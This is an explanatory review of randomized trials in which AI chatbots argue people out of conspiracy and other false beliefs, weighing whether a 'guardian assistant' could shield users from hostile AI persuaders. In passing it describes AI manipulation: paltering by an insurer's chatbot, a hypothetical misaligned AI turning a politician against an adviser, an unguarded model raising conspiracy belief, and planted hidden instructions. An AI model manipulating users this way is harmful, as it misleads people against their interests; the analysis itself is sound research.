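# Can conversations with AI correct false beliefs, and would that protect people from a hostile AI?

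## What a guardian assistant is, and what evidence it would need

Since 2024, researchers have run randomized trials of *correction dialogues*, in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, uses evidence to argue against a false belief held by the person it is talking with. In the best-known trial, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that one short conversation lowered belief in conspiracy theories. Such results matter for countering misinformation in general, and they also raise the more specific hope that a personal AI could protect its user from other AIs.

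A *guardian assistant* is an AI that works for one user and helps that user notice, check or resist attempts to mislead them. Its opponent is a *hostile persuader*, an AI that tries to change a person's beliefs or choices against that person's interests. The persuader could be a fraudster's chatbot or a far more capable system with its own goals.

Suppose a man of 68 asks the chatbot on an insurer's website what to do with his savings. The chatbot recommends an annuity. It truthfully tells him that the insurer is solvent, the income is guaranteed, and plenty of people his age buy one, but it leaves out the charge for withdrawing money in the first seven years. A guardian assistant that could read the conversation would point out the omission and suggest a question, such as what he would pay to withdraw the money in year three. Misleading someone by selecting and arranging true statements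 is called *paltering*. It is harder to catch than a lie because someone who fact-checked each sentence would find no errors.

Several groups have sketched or built assistants like this. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google, describes an "epistemic backstop" against manipulation and deception, an agent that could flag fallacies and factual errors in political debate and in whatever else a person reads. It also proposes "epistemic levelers", agents that could sit in on a consultation with a broker, lawyer or doctor, explain the jargon and check the advice for conflicts of interest. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes a "guardian angel" that monitors a user's mail, chats and documents. Depending on the danger, it might do nothing, show a faint visual cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning. A companion piece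 on collective epistemics, also among the *Design Sketches*, describes a "rhetoric layer" that underlines selective quotation and other manipulative moves as a person reads. *LLM Wardens* (2026) reports tests of a working version, a second model that reads the conversation and advises the user but cannot block anything. The most ambitious proposal, *Guardian Angels* (2026), is for a model that keeps learning to imitate its one user and screens all of that user's incoming messages.

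The correction trials seem to support all of these. If a chatbot can talk a committed believer out of a conspiracy theory in a few minutes, a similar chatbot on the user's side should be able to undo a hostile persuader's work. Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that models persuade by citing evidence and making arguments, much as people do, and that the usual psychological tricks matter less. If so, the side with the better evidence should have the advantage, which makes the inference more attractive.

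This reasoning has a logical gap. In a correction trial, researchers tell the AI which belief to argue against. A guardian assistant has to work out for itself which of the day's many messages is misleading, and the annuity chatbot sounds much like an honest one.

### How a trial measures a change of belief

A participant first rates a statement from 0 to 100. On the scale that Costello and colleagues used, 0 meant "definitely false", 50 "uncertain" and 100 "definitely true". In their trial participants named the belief themselves; this *focal belief* is the one they then discussed with the AI. A computer assigns each participant at random either to a correction dialogue or to a *control conversation*, a chat with the AI on an unrelated subject. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The effect is the change in the treated group minus the change in the control group:

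effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

If the treated group's average falls from 80 to 64 while the control group's falls from 80 to 78, the effect is (−16) − (−2) = −14 points.

The control group's average rating can fall without any persuasion, because people rarely give exactly the same number twice and trials like this one keep only those whose first rating is above the midpoint. Some of them qualified by answering a little higher than they usually would, and their second answers drift back down. Random assignment spreads such people evenly across the two groups, on average, so subtracting the control group's change from the treatment group's removes the drift. Researchers often estimate the same effect using a regression that adjusts for the first rating, which usually gives a more precise estimate.

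A fall in belief from 80 to 64 is 16 points, or 20 percent of the starting level. The same 16-point fall from 50 would be 32 percent. An average fall of 16 points can come from everybody shifting somewhat or from a minority shifting a lot, so neither figure means that one believer in five gave up the belief. A group that ends at an average of 64 still leans towards believing.

Good trials are also *preregistered*, which means the researchers file their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect data. That makes it much harder to measure a dozen outcomes and report only the one that came out well.

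Two weaknesses remain. People who have just spent several minutes being argued with can guess which way the researchers expect their rating to move, while people in the control group, who chatted about something unrelated, get no such hint. Also, a lower rating for a false claim does not by itself show *discernment*, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, because someone who came away doubting everything would rate the false claim lower too.

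### What researchers thought before 2024

The prevailing view was that facts could do little to change conspiracy beliefs. In *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories*, Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka (2017) sorted the motives behind such beliefs into the wish to understand one's surroundings, to feel safe and in control, and to think well of oneself and one's group. In *Belief in conspiracy theories*, Van Prooijen and Douglas (2018) wrote that negative emotions, not rational deliberation, cause these beliefs. If a belief meets a need, its holder has a reason to explain counter-evidence away, and conspiracy theories make that easy because believers can treat missing evidence as proof of a thorough cover-up.

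Part of this account had little evidence behind it. Douglas and colleagues themselves noted that the little research on the question did not show that conspiracy beliefs satisfy the needs that draw people to them. But the practical results were also discouraging. O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants and found that most interventions did not change conspiracy beliefs. The most effective ones taught critical thinking or encouraged an analytical mindset. *Fighting fire with fire*, a later paper reviewing this and other reviews, calls the overall picture "modest and mixed".

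Costello and colleagues instead proposed that the same attempts had failed because the counter-evidence was too generic. Committed believers often know more about their theory than the sceptic they are arguing with, and two believers in the same theory may rely on different evidence, so a standard rebuttal can miss a particular person's reasons. A language model offered a way to test this explanation because it can answer whatever the person brings up.

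A separate body of research dealt with corrections of scientific misinformation, such as the story that COVID-19 vaccines contained microchips, and it ran into a dispute of its own. In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023), Chan and Albarracín pooled 205 effect sizes from 74 reports, covering 60,861 people, and concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were on average not successful. Their average was d = 0.19, which became 0.11 after they fixed errors in the coding of the data; both figures were statistically indistinguishable from zero. (The statistic d expresses a difference in standard deviations. If ratings on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a d of 0.11 is a little under 3 points.)

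Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, replied that the null result came from averaging the correction effect with the persistence effect. The correction effect is how far belief falls after people read the correction. The persistence effect is how far belief still remains above its level before people saw the misinformation. The meta-analysis gave persistence a minus sign before averaging.

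Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, shows why averaging correction and persistence effects is misleading, using the example of fake evidence that eating ants cures COVID. If belief starts at 10, rises to 50 when participants read the evidence, and drops to 30 when they read the correction, then the correction removed 20 points and 20 persist. Averaging the correction (+20) with the persistence (−20) gives zero, even though the correction undid half of the damage. Simmons compares this to telling a dieter who hoped to lose ten pounds and lost five that the diet had no effect. In the corrected data, the separate averages were d = 0.48 for correction and d = −0.39 for persistence, but Simmons advises against citing even these because the underlying studies differ so much.

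Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended the pooling. Only 28 percent of the experiments measured both effects, so combining them let the analysis use far more of the data for its stated purpose of finding out what makes corrections work better or worse. They also pointed to signs of publication bias, since studies in which corrections failed seemed to be missing from the literature. They estimated the correction effect alone at d = 0.39 and denied ever suggesting that corrections do nothing.

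The two sides also disagreed about how often others had misread the result. Butler and colleagues counted 18 of 52 citing papers that took it to mean corrections are ineffective; Chan and Albarracín counted six. Much of the gap comes from papers that reported a failure of "debunking". Chan and Albarracín did not count these as misreadings, because "debunking" was the name of the pooled measure, but few readers would notice the distinction.

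Butler and colleagues have the stronger case on the question most people have in mind, which is whether a correction lowers belief in a false claim. Corrections do lower it, but only partly. The size of the effect is less certain, because publication bias would inflate the 0.39 estimate. The persistence result also matters for guardian assistants, because a hostile persuader can build on whatever belief remains. In many of these experiments, participants first encountered the false claim during the study, and correcting such a claim is probably easier than correcting a belief someone has held for years.

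### Six conditions

For the correction trials to support a guardian assistant, six things have to hold. They get harder roughly in order.

1. The dialogue has to correct beliefs. This means a fall in the focal belief, measured against a control conversation, that other researchers can reproduce. Given how many earlier interventions failed, one striking trial is not enough.

2. The effect has to last. Ordinary corrections often fade within days or weeks, according to the research that *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* cites. How much this matters depends on the design. An assistant that speaks up just before the man signs for the annuity needs its warning to hold for an hour. One that has to counter months of steady propaganda needs either a durable effect or a user willing to hear the same warning again and again.

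3. It has to extend to other beliefs and other people. Famous conspiracy theories come with a large public record of rebuttals, which a language model has probably absorbed in training. A false story about someone's bank, or about a colleague, has no such record. Participants in these trials have also agreed to sit through a conversation with an AI, which plenty of people would refuse.

4. The effect has to depend on truth, and not on persuasive force alone. If a model moves people equally well in either direction, then a correction trial mostly shows that models are persuasive, and a hostile persuader has the same gift. The direct test is to have the AI argue for falsehoods as well. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports one such test, in which a version of the model GPT-4o without its usual guardrails raised conspiracy belief as effectively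 as it lowered it. That is awkward for the optimistic reading, though one model's result does not settle the matter.

5. It has to survive an opponent who is also persuading. In a standard correction trial nobody argues back on behalf of the false belief. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* imagines a politician whose trusted AI wants to turn them against a longtime adviser. The suspicion reaches the politician from several directions over a month, through staff, a think-tank report and constituents' emails, all of which the AI has shaped, and a request for the case against it brings up only the weakest counterarguments. A second AI helps only if it is motivated to expose the lie and is in a position to see it. The guardian may also be the weaker machine. Readers of *Guardian Angels* objected that a model small enough for home hardware would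 trail the best attackers, while one running on rented servers could be hacked and turned against its owner. Marchal and colleagues point out that attackers can also plant misleading data or hidden instructions in the material an assistant reads.

6. People have to use the assistant, and heed it when they should. Forethought expects that many people will not care enough to seek such tools out, and that an unreliable one would simply annoy them. Noticing manipulation is not the same as resisting it, either: *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) observes that a user may recognize an agent as manipulative and still follow its advice, while another never spots the manipulation and rejects the advice anyway. Then there are *false alarms*, warnings about conversations that were honest. Imagine that 10 of a user's 1,000 conversations are manipulative, and that the assistant flags nine of those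 ten but also 5 percent of the honest ones. It will issue about 59 warnings, of which roughly 50 are false. A user who learns to ignore them is behaving quite sensibly, and will ignore the nine that mattered too.

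## The 2024 trial with conspiracy believers and its 2026 correction

Costello and colleagues ran two studies in the first three months of 2024 with American adults who take online surveys for money. The published paper contained data errors. Their corrected data, released in September 2026, show about the same main result, a fall in belief of roughly 20 percent. But the correction shrinks the sample, so the more detailed figures from 2024 are best treated as close approximations.

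### From a written belief to a second rating

Each participant first described a conspiracy theory they found credible, then set out on the next page the evidence or events that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, condensed both answers into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 to 100.

In Study 1, 1,055 people completed these first steps, and 72 percent qualified for the analysis. About 21 percent named no theory, or named something the AI did not classify as conspiratorial. The rest rated their belief below 50 or said the AI had summarized it wrongly. The 72 percent is probably too high for the general public, since participants had just rated 15 famous conspiracy theories and may have picked up ideas from the list. In Study 2, which left out the list and used a more neutral question, 65 percent qualified.

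In Study 1, a random 60 percent of those who qualified got a correction dialogue. The others had a control conversation about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone knew they would be talking to an AI. For the correction dialogues, the model received the participant's own explanation and rating, along with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them out of the belief. It had no web search and relied on its training. After three rounds, which averaged 8.4 minutes in total, the participant rated the same sentence again.

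*Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) describes such a conversation from the user's side. Dollman, who was not one of the trial's authors, tried the version they had made public at debunkbot.com and argued that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, pointing out how close the laboratory was to the first outbreak. The bot opened by praising Dollman's openness to other perspectives and agreed that it was natural to question such coincidences. When Dollman brought up distrust of large organizations and bias among scientists, the bot granted that these were important points. Its third message was just as friendly and thanked Dollman for being candid. About three quarters of the way through, Dollman asked for the one piece of evidence that most damaged the lab-leak theory, and only then got what seemed to be the bot's best argument. Dollman complained that the bot was too reactive, always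 debating on the believer's terms when it could have led with its strongest point.

The lab-leak theory is still disputed, yet the bot's instructions called any belief a visitor entered "epistemically fraught". Screening in the trial was similar, because the AI checked whether a statement was a conspiracy theory but not whether it was false. So the model never had to decide which beliefs deserved correcting, which a guardian assistant would have to do. The exchanges on the public site were also lopsided, since most of the bot's messages ran to more than 400 words and most of the visitors' to fewer than 50, and the visitors had to answer alone.

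### How far belief fell

In Study 1, the dialogue lowered the focal belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did (95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, 13.8 to 19.7). In Study 2, the effect was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). Relative to its starting level, belief in Study 1 fell by 21.4 percent in the treated group and 1.0 percent in the control group. In Study 2, it fell by 19.4 percent in the treated group and 2.9 percent in the control group.

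After the dialogue, 27.4 percent of the treated participants in Study 1 rated their theory below the midpoint of 50, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group. Nearly three quarters of the treated participants still rated it at 50 or above. A few of those who crossed the midpoint needed to move very little, since someone who started at exactly 50 could cross by dropping one point. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a later set of experiments on why the dialogue works, counted only people who began above 50. In its one experiment with a control group, 23.1 percent crossed after a dialogue and 1.5 percent after a chat about something else.

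The 2024 paper also reported the effects in standard deviations, as d = 1.15 and d = 0.79. Both are much larger than the average of 0.16 that Costello and colleagues cite from a meta-analysis of earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs, but some of the difference comes from how d is calculated. Dividing 16.8 by 1.15 gives a standard deviation of about 15 points, which is narrow because the trial excluded people who started below 50. Ratings spread out after a dialogue. In one of the 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 15.6 before the dialogue and 24.6 afterwards. With the wider spread, 16.8 points would be a d of about 0.7. That would still be large for an eight-minute conversation, but because d depends on which spread is used, points are safer for comparing trials.

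Participants were rating a sentence that an AI had written, often with their own evidence included, so someone might lower the rating because one detail had turned out to be wrong while still believing in the plot as firmly as before. Costello and colleagues tested this on 303 people whose focal belief closely matched one of the 15 theories in the Study 1 list, which had fixed wording. Their ratings of the listed theory fell by 12.0 points relative to the control group, so the AI's phrasing does not explain most of the effect. The researchers also ran a smaller supplementary study through Lucid, a survey supplier whose respondents tend to pay less attention, and found an effect of 11.0 points (5.9 to 16.1).

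The dialogue worked on political theories that people feel strongly about, lowering belief in fraud at the 2020 US presidential election by 10.6 points and belief in COVID-19 conspiracies by 11.8. Belief fell by 9.1 points among the tenth of participants most inclined to conspiracy theories in general, who endorsed nearly all of the 15 theories listed.

The theory's personal importance made more of a difference. Among people who called it extremely important to their worldview, the estimated effect was 5.8 points, with an interval starting just above zero, at 0.3. A second method, which uses machine learning to estimate separate effects for different kinds of participant, gave a median of 9.7 points for the same people. The effect on them is probably real and probably smaller than average, but its size remains uncertain.

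Even these participants had signed up for paid surveys and were willing to write about their beliefs and read several long replies. Someone who organizes rallies, or whose friends all share the theory and talk of little else, may be harder to persuade. Costello and colleagues make this point and doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. The effect was also larger among participants who trusted AI and among those who trusted institutions.

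### Other theories, intentions and accuracy

Study 1 also measured *spillover*, a change in beliefs that the conversation did not cover. Participants rated the 15 listed theories before and after, and the researchers left out any that matched the focal belief. Average belief in the others fell by 3.1 points in the treated group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Belief in the listed theories that a participant had believed at the start fell by 9.4 points after a dialogue and 3.3 after a control conversation, so the dialogue accounts for about 6 points of the fall.

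Spillover of that size suggests that some people became more cautious about believing in secret plots generally. It could also mean that they guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered the other questions to match. Ratings taken right after the conversation cannot distinguish between these explanations. Follow-up surveys help a little, and in this trial the effect was still present after two months.

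In Study 2, participants said after a dialogue that they were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their focal theory, and more willing to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Both effects were about 0.4 standardized units. Intentions to join a protest in support of the theory barely changed, though few participants had intended to protest to begin with.

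The researchers tried to measure behavior by asking each participant to sign a petition that GPT-4 Turbo wrote and that was meant to oppose their theory. Many of the petitions did not oppose the theory at all. For instance, a believer in a government cover-up of aliens got a petition calling for more government transparency about aliens. Of the 404 petitions that at least two outside raters judged, only 199 had a majority of raters who thought they opposed the theory, and the researchers dropped the measure. All the remaining evidence is what people said they believed and what they said they would do.

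To check whether the AI had argued honestly, the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to assess all 128 claims in sample conversations from the 11 main topics. The fact-checker rated 127 claims true, one misleading and none false, and saw no liberal or conservative slant in any of them. This is reassuring about invented facts, a common worry with language models in early 2024. But the sample was small, drawn from well over a thousand dialogues, and checking claims one at a time would not reveal paltering (misleading people with true statements).

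About 1.2 percent of participants, roughly two dozen people, named a conspiracy that really took place, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The model had the same instruction to talk them out of it. Their belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, but the interval runs from −39 to +52, so that figure is close to useless on its own. The difference between the effects on true and false conspiracies is better evidence. It was 20.6 points, with an interval of 8.0 to 33.1. Perhaps these participants could tell that the arguments were weak, or perhaps GPT-4 Turbo conceded that MK Ultra had happened, in which case the result reflects the model's honesty more than the participants' discernment. Either way, the sample is far too small to show that truth protects a belief from a persuasive AI.

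### The errors and the correction

In February 2026 the paper won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*. In May its authors told the journal they had learned of inconsistencies in the reporting, and of faults in the public dataset that made some published values hard to reproduce.

*Science* responded in June with an editorial expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a paper while the journal looks into it. Phelan's public summary for the journal, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, said that the rules for screening participants differed between the manuscript and the published analysis code, and that an error in merging code had left stitched-together records in the public data that did not belong there. The authors had by then sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported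 that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello predicted that none of the findings would change, but would not give details while the journal's evaluation continued.

Some of the errors are visible in the 2024 manuscript without the data. For Study 1, Costello and colleagues start with 1,190 people and list how many they lost at each stage. Subtracting these losses leaves 753, but they report a sample of 774. For Study 2, they report 1,553 participants, but their counts of men, women and people of another gender add up to 1,407. The difference matches the 9.4 percent of participants whose belief the AI had summarized inaccurately. Costello and colleagues say they excluded these people, so 1,553 seems to be the count before that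 exclusion.

The corrected data came out on September 29, 2026, as a new version of the trial's public archive, *Data from* (2024), by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. After consistent screening, 748 people remain in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2. Of these 2,094, the primary analyses use the 2,044 who gave a rating both before and after the conversation. The original abstract had 2,190, so the correction removes a net 146 people, a little under 7 percent. The new abstract keeps the headline figure of about 20 percent and the claims about persistence, spillover and entrenched believers.

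A separate calculation suggests that the effects in points depend little on the choice of sample. For their November 2026 paper, Costello and colleagues re-estimated the 2024 effects for a participant with average trust in AI, using 753 people from Study 1 and 1,302 from Study 2. These samples do not quite match the corrected ones, so the estimates are not the official corrected values.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
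|---|---|---|
| Sample in the 2024 manuscript | 774 | 1,553 |
| Sample in the corrected data | 748 | 1,346 |
| Effect as published in 2024, in points | 16.8 (13.8 to 19.7) | 12.3 (10.1 to 14.7) |
| Effect as estimated again in November 2026, in points | 17.0 (14.5 to 19.6) | 12.8 (10.9 to 14.8) |

Both effects are larger than before, by half a point at most. *Science* does not appear to have published a final correction as of early December 2026. The errors were careless, and the published sample sizes don't add up, but the errors do not seem to have produced the result.

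### Checks by other people

All of those recalculations come from the original authors. Dollman's analysis is sometimes useful as an outside view, but it does not reanalyse the trial, although its subtitle presents it as a replication. It covers visitors to debunkbot.com, which drew more than 30,000 people in its first few months, mostly after news coverage of the paper. The great majority left without finishing. Those who stayed were very different from the trial's participants. 68 percent leaned Democratic, and more had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma.

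Of these visitors, 61 percent ended less certain of the theory they had entered, 23 percent did not change, and 17 percent became more certain. The most common pair of ratings was 100 before and 100 after, given by 9 percent of visitors. Another 6 percent gave 0 both times, so they had never believed the theory, and Dollman suspects that a fair number of visitors were joking. Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the 61 percent came from persuasion, ordinary drift, or people trying the bot for fun. Still, many unpaid visitors also lowered their ratings, though they could tell from the site's name what the bot was for.

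A new experiment is a better check on a trial with messy data. In the 2026 paper's experiment with a control group, Costello and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and found an effect of 13.1 points, between the two results from 2024. Replications by other researchers would be stronger evidence. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who had commented on the original paper for *The New York Times*, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced its results in two independent experiments. This is encouraging, but he gave no effect sizes or sample sizes there, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is.

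## Repeat trials with other beliefs, people and models

Repeating an experiment can show that its result was not a fluke. But a hostile persuader can pick any subject and any target, so a guardian assistant would have to work across many subjects and people. It therefore matters whether dialogues also correct beliefs that are tied to prejudice, only a few days old, or about a medical decision, and whether models other than OpenAI's are also effective.

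*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) tested AI dialogues on beliefs tied to prejudice. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials run within days of political shootings. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) and *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou et al., 2025) tested chatbots aimed at persuading parents to have their children vaccinated against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues) is a useful comparison because it tested reading material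 instead of an AI dialogue.

| Trial | Outcome | Country | Model | People | Effect against an unrelated chat, unrelated lessons or nothing (points) | Effect against written text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabb and colleagues | Belief in an antisemitic conspiracy theory | US | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,224 | Down 13.1 | Down 9.3, against a short notice |
| Costello, Rabb and colleagues | Belief in own theory about the 2024 shooting of Donald Trump | US | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 472 | Down 7.0 | Down 5.6, against a list of facts |
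| Costello, Rabb and colleagues | Belief in own theory about the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk | US | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,042 | Down 7.5 | Down 6.5, against a list of facts |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Intention to vaccinate a child against HPV | US, UK, Canada | GPT-4o | 1,297 | Up 12.1 (long replies), up 8.4 (short replies) | 1.4 and 5.1 lower than a leaflet |
| Hou et al. | Daughter vaccinated against HPV, or booked in | China | LLM chatbot | 2,671 | 7.1% against 1.8% | No such group |
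| Stagnaro and colleagues | Trust in US elections generally, and in the 2020 election | US | None | 871 | Up 9.6 and up 10.9 | No such group |

Models from three companies shifted people's beliefs in the intended direction, so the 2024 result probably did not depend on a quirk of GPT-4 Turbo. The table cannot be used to rank the models, though, because the trials also differed in subject and in their rules for admitting participants.

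### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

In January 2025, Rabb and colleagues showed some 2,400 American adults six claims, such as that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. About half (1,224) rated at least one claim above 50. As in the 2024 trial, these people explained the claim they believed most and rated an AI's summary of it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then tried to talk some of them out of it. The researchers told it to make the strongest case it could, avoid flattery, and focus on facts instead of scolding.

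One comparison group chatted with Claude about the pros and cons of working from home. Another had the same chat and then read a notice that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous. The notice made the researchers' opinion of the belief obvious but contained no evidence against it.

The dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points relative to the plain chat (95 percent confidence interval 10.5 to 15.7) and by 9.3 points relative to the notice (6.4 to 12.1). The notice alone therefore lowered belief by about 4 points relative to the plain chat. The comparison with the notice is the best available evidence that people were not simply lowering their ratings to please the researchers. It doesn't rule this out, because several minutes of polite argument may create more pressure to give way than a single message does.

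When participants rated the original survey claim instead of the AI's summary, the effect was 11.7 points. It was weaker among people with the strongest antisemitic beliefs overall and among those who viewed Jews least favorably.

The reasons people gave varied widely. Rabb and colleagues analyzed the statements of 112 people who discussed the idea that Jewish groups are deliberately changing America's demographic makeup. Of the claims made in support of this idea, 60 percent were each made by only one participant. No prepared rebuttal could have covered them all, which fits Costello and his co-authors' 2024 explanation of why generic corrections had failed.

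Participants also rated how favorably they saw Jews, from 0 to 100, before and after. Across all participants, the dialogue made no clear difference (up 1.0 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 2.5), so people can lose some confidence in a claim about a group without coming to like the group more. Among the 266 people who started below 50, the dialogue raised favorability by 7.3 points relative to the plain chat (3.5 to 11.2) and by 6.1 relative to the notice. The researchers had planned in advance to check whether starting attitudes mattered, rather than searching through subgroups for an effect. Still, 266 people spread over three groups is a small sample, and a simple comparison of the groups a month later no longer showed the change.

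### Theories about events a few days old

Costello, Rabb and colleagues began their first trial three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024. Almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, and a language model had no long record of rebuttals to draw on. Within a week of the shooting, half of Americans had heard the claim that it was staged. The second trial ran about a week after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when rather more was known about the suspect.

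Half of the participants had a dialogue of at least five rounds with Gemini, Google's model. A quarter read 15 fact-checked statements about the event, with citations, and the remaining quarter debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions. The dialogue lowered belief in the participant's own theory by about 7 points compared with the chat about pets. The list of facts lowered it by only about 1 point.

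That is roughly half the effect of the 2024 trial. The shortage of facts is one likely reason, but the researchers also included people whose views an AI classified as only possibly conspiratorial, and some of them had weak beliefs to begin with. The dialogue had less effect on other outcomes. After the Trump shooting, it did not raise trust in the official explanation, though officials had explained little. After the Kirk killing, it raised trust by 5.1 points relative to the chat about pets, but was not clearly more effective than the list of facts.

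With so little evidence available about the Trump shooting, Gemini's replies contained fewer sentences of evidence and reasoning than in dialogues about classic conspiracy theories. They more often stressed how much was still unknown, asked open questions or recommended credible sources. On the Kirk killing, Gemini went back to arguing mostly from evidence.

Advice to wait until more is known is sensible in the first week after a shooting, but it would also reduce belief in a suspicion that later turned out to be right. A fall in belief here is therefore a weaker sign that the suspicion was false than a fall caused by good evidence would be. Costello, Rabb and colleagues acknowledge that some unfolding events may involve a real conspiracy, and they hope the dialogue would fail in those cases.

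Gemini also made a worse mistake in 34 conversations, when it told participants that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before he was. A guardian assistant that did this would talk its user out of a true belief at the time when false stories spread fastest. Access to current news should reduce such errors, but the assistant would then have to decide which early reports to trust.

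In the Trump trial, 32 participants quit during or after the debunking dialogue, compared with three of those who chatted about pets instead. The researchers took the cautious approach of counting the beliefs of those who quit as unchanged.

### Trust in elections, without an AI dialogue

Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 871 conservative Republicans in the four days before the 2024 presidential election. The treatment group read about 24 illustrated modules on matters such as the chain of custody for ballots and voting by non-citizens, with a quiz after each. They earned small bonuses for correct answers about the facts and nothing for changing their minds. The control group took similar lessons on the three branches of government. Both groups had an AI assistant, but it only answered questions that participants chose to ask, so the experiment tested the effect of the reading rather than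 of a correction dialogue.

General trust in elections rose by 9.6 points and trust in the 2020 result by 10.9. Among people who had started below the midpoint, both rose by about 15 points. Shorter corrections had been much less effective on this subject. Stagnaro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers successfully debunked particular claims about the 2022 Arizona governor's race, but voters' broader belief in election fraud did not change.

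So plain text can shift a belief that has become part of a political identity, if people get plenty of it and are paid to learn it. The much shorter dialogues in the 2024 trial had a similar effect on belief in fraud at the 2020 election, though the scales and participants differ too much for a precise comparison. A chatbot's most likely advantage here is that it can address a person's specific doubt directly, without two dozen lessons on other topics.

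### Climate doubts that shifted, and some that barely did

In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues asked 1,947 people to describe their main reservation about climate change. A conversation with an AI made them less convinced of that reservation, while a standard message about the scientific consensus had no significant effect on it. Both made people's general attitudes more favorable to climate action, but the AI had a larger effect. The dialogue also worked on Republicans, though less well than on Democrats and independents.

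This trial only partly tested whether AI can correct false beliefs. The most common reservation, from 15 percent of participants, was that climate change has natural causes, which is a factual claim that evidence can contradict. The next most common was feeling overwhelmed by the problem, followed by worry about the economic cost of climate policies. An AI that helps someone feel less overwhelmed is offering encouragement, not correcting a false belief, and it may simply be taking a side if it talks them out of worrying about costs.

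Researchers at the University of Queensland had less success with climate sceptics. *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate scepticism* reports that conversations with ChatGPT reduced scepticism modestly, that results varied between studies, and that the effects tended to fade. According to Scimex's summary for journalists, *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*, the researchers concluded that language models can shift attitudes but are "no silver bullet".

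*Evaluating generative AI's potential to dispel misinformation about wind farms* (Pearson, Hornsey and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants who held beliefs against wind farms. Three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT lowered their agreement with misinformation and raised their support for pro-wind policies. But the conversations were not always more effective than static information, and some of the effects faded.

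In a small study by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, 149 American undergraduates used ChatGPT to check information about flu vaccination and climate change. On a seven-point scale, their average misconception score fell from 2.93 to 2.43 for the flu vaccine but stayed at 2.20 for climate. The students had few climate misconceptions to begin with. The study had no control group, so the fall in the flu score might have other causes.

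In most of these trials, the researchers chose the goal and the AI led the argument. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial closer to ordinary use, in which 1,201 people who already cared about the climate started the conversation themselves to learn which actions help. Their misperceptions fell and they became more willing to take high-impact steps. The result is encouraging for users who look for information, as these people did, but it is weak evidence about those who don't.

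### When a leaflet does as well

Sehgal and colleagues' vaccine trial is the clearest setback for chatbots. They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada who had a child eligible for the HPV vaccine and said the child had not had it or that they were unsure. On average, the parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100. One group got no message. Another had to spend at least three minutes reading their government's leaflet of about 600 words. Two more groups spent at least three minutes talking with GPT-4o, which had been given each parent's main reason for holding back. With one group it replied at its usual length, and with the other it used a conversational tone and at most three sentences at a time.

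The leaflet raised the parents' stated intention by 13.5 points relative to no message, the usual chatbot by 12.1 and the brief one by 8.4. The difference between the leaflet and the usual chatbot was too small to be sure of, but the leaflet clearly did better than the brief chatbot. After 45 days only the leaflet still had a statistically significant effect. This is weaker evidence against the chatbots than it seems, because by then the difference between the leaflet and either chatbot was also too small to be sure of.

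None of the three increased the number of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated. Only 82 children had been vaccinated by day 45, too few to detect a modest effect. In the two chatbot groups, 39 and 33 parents opened the survey but didn't give a final answer, compared with nine in the leaflet group.

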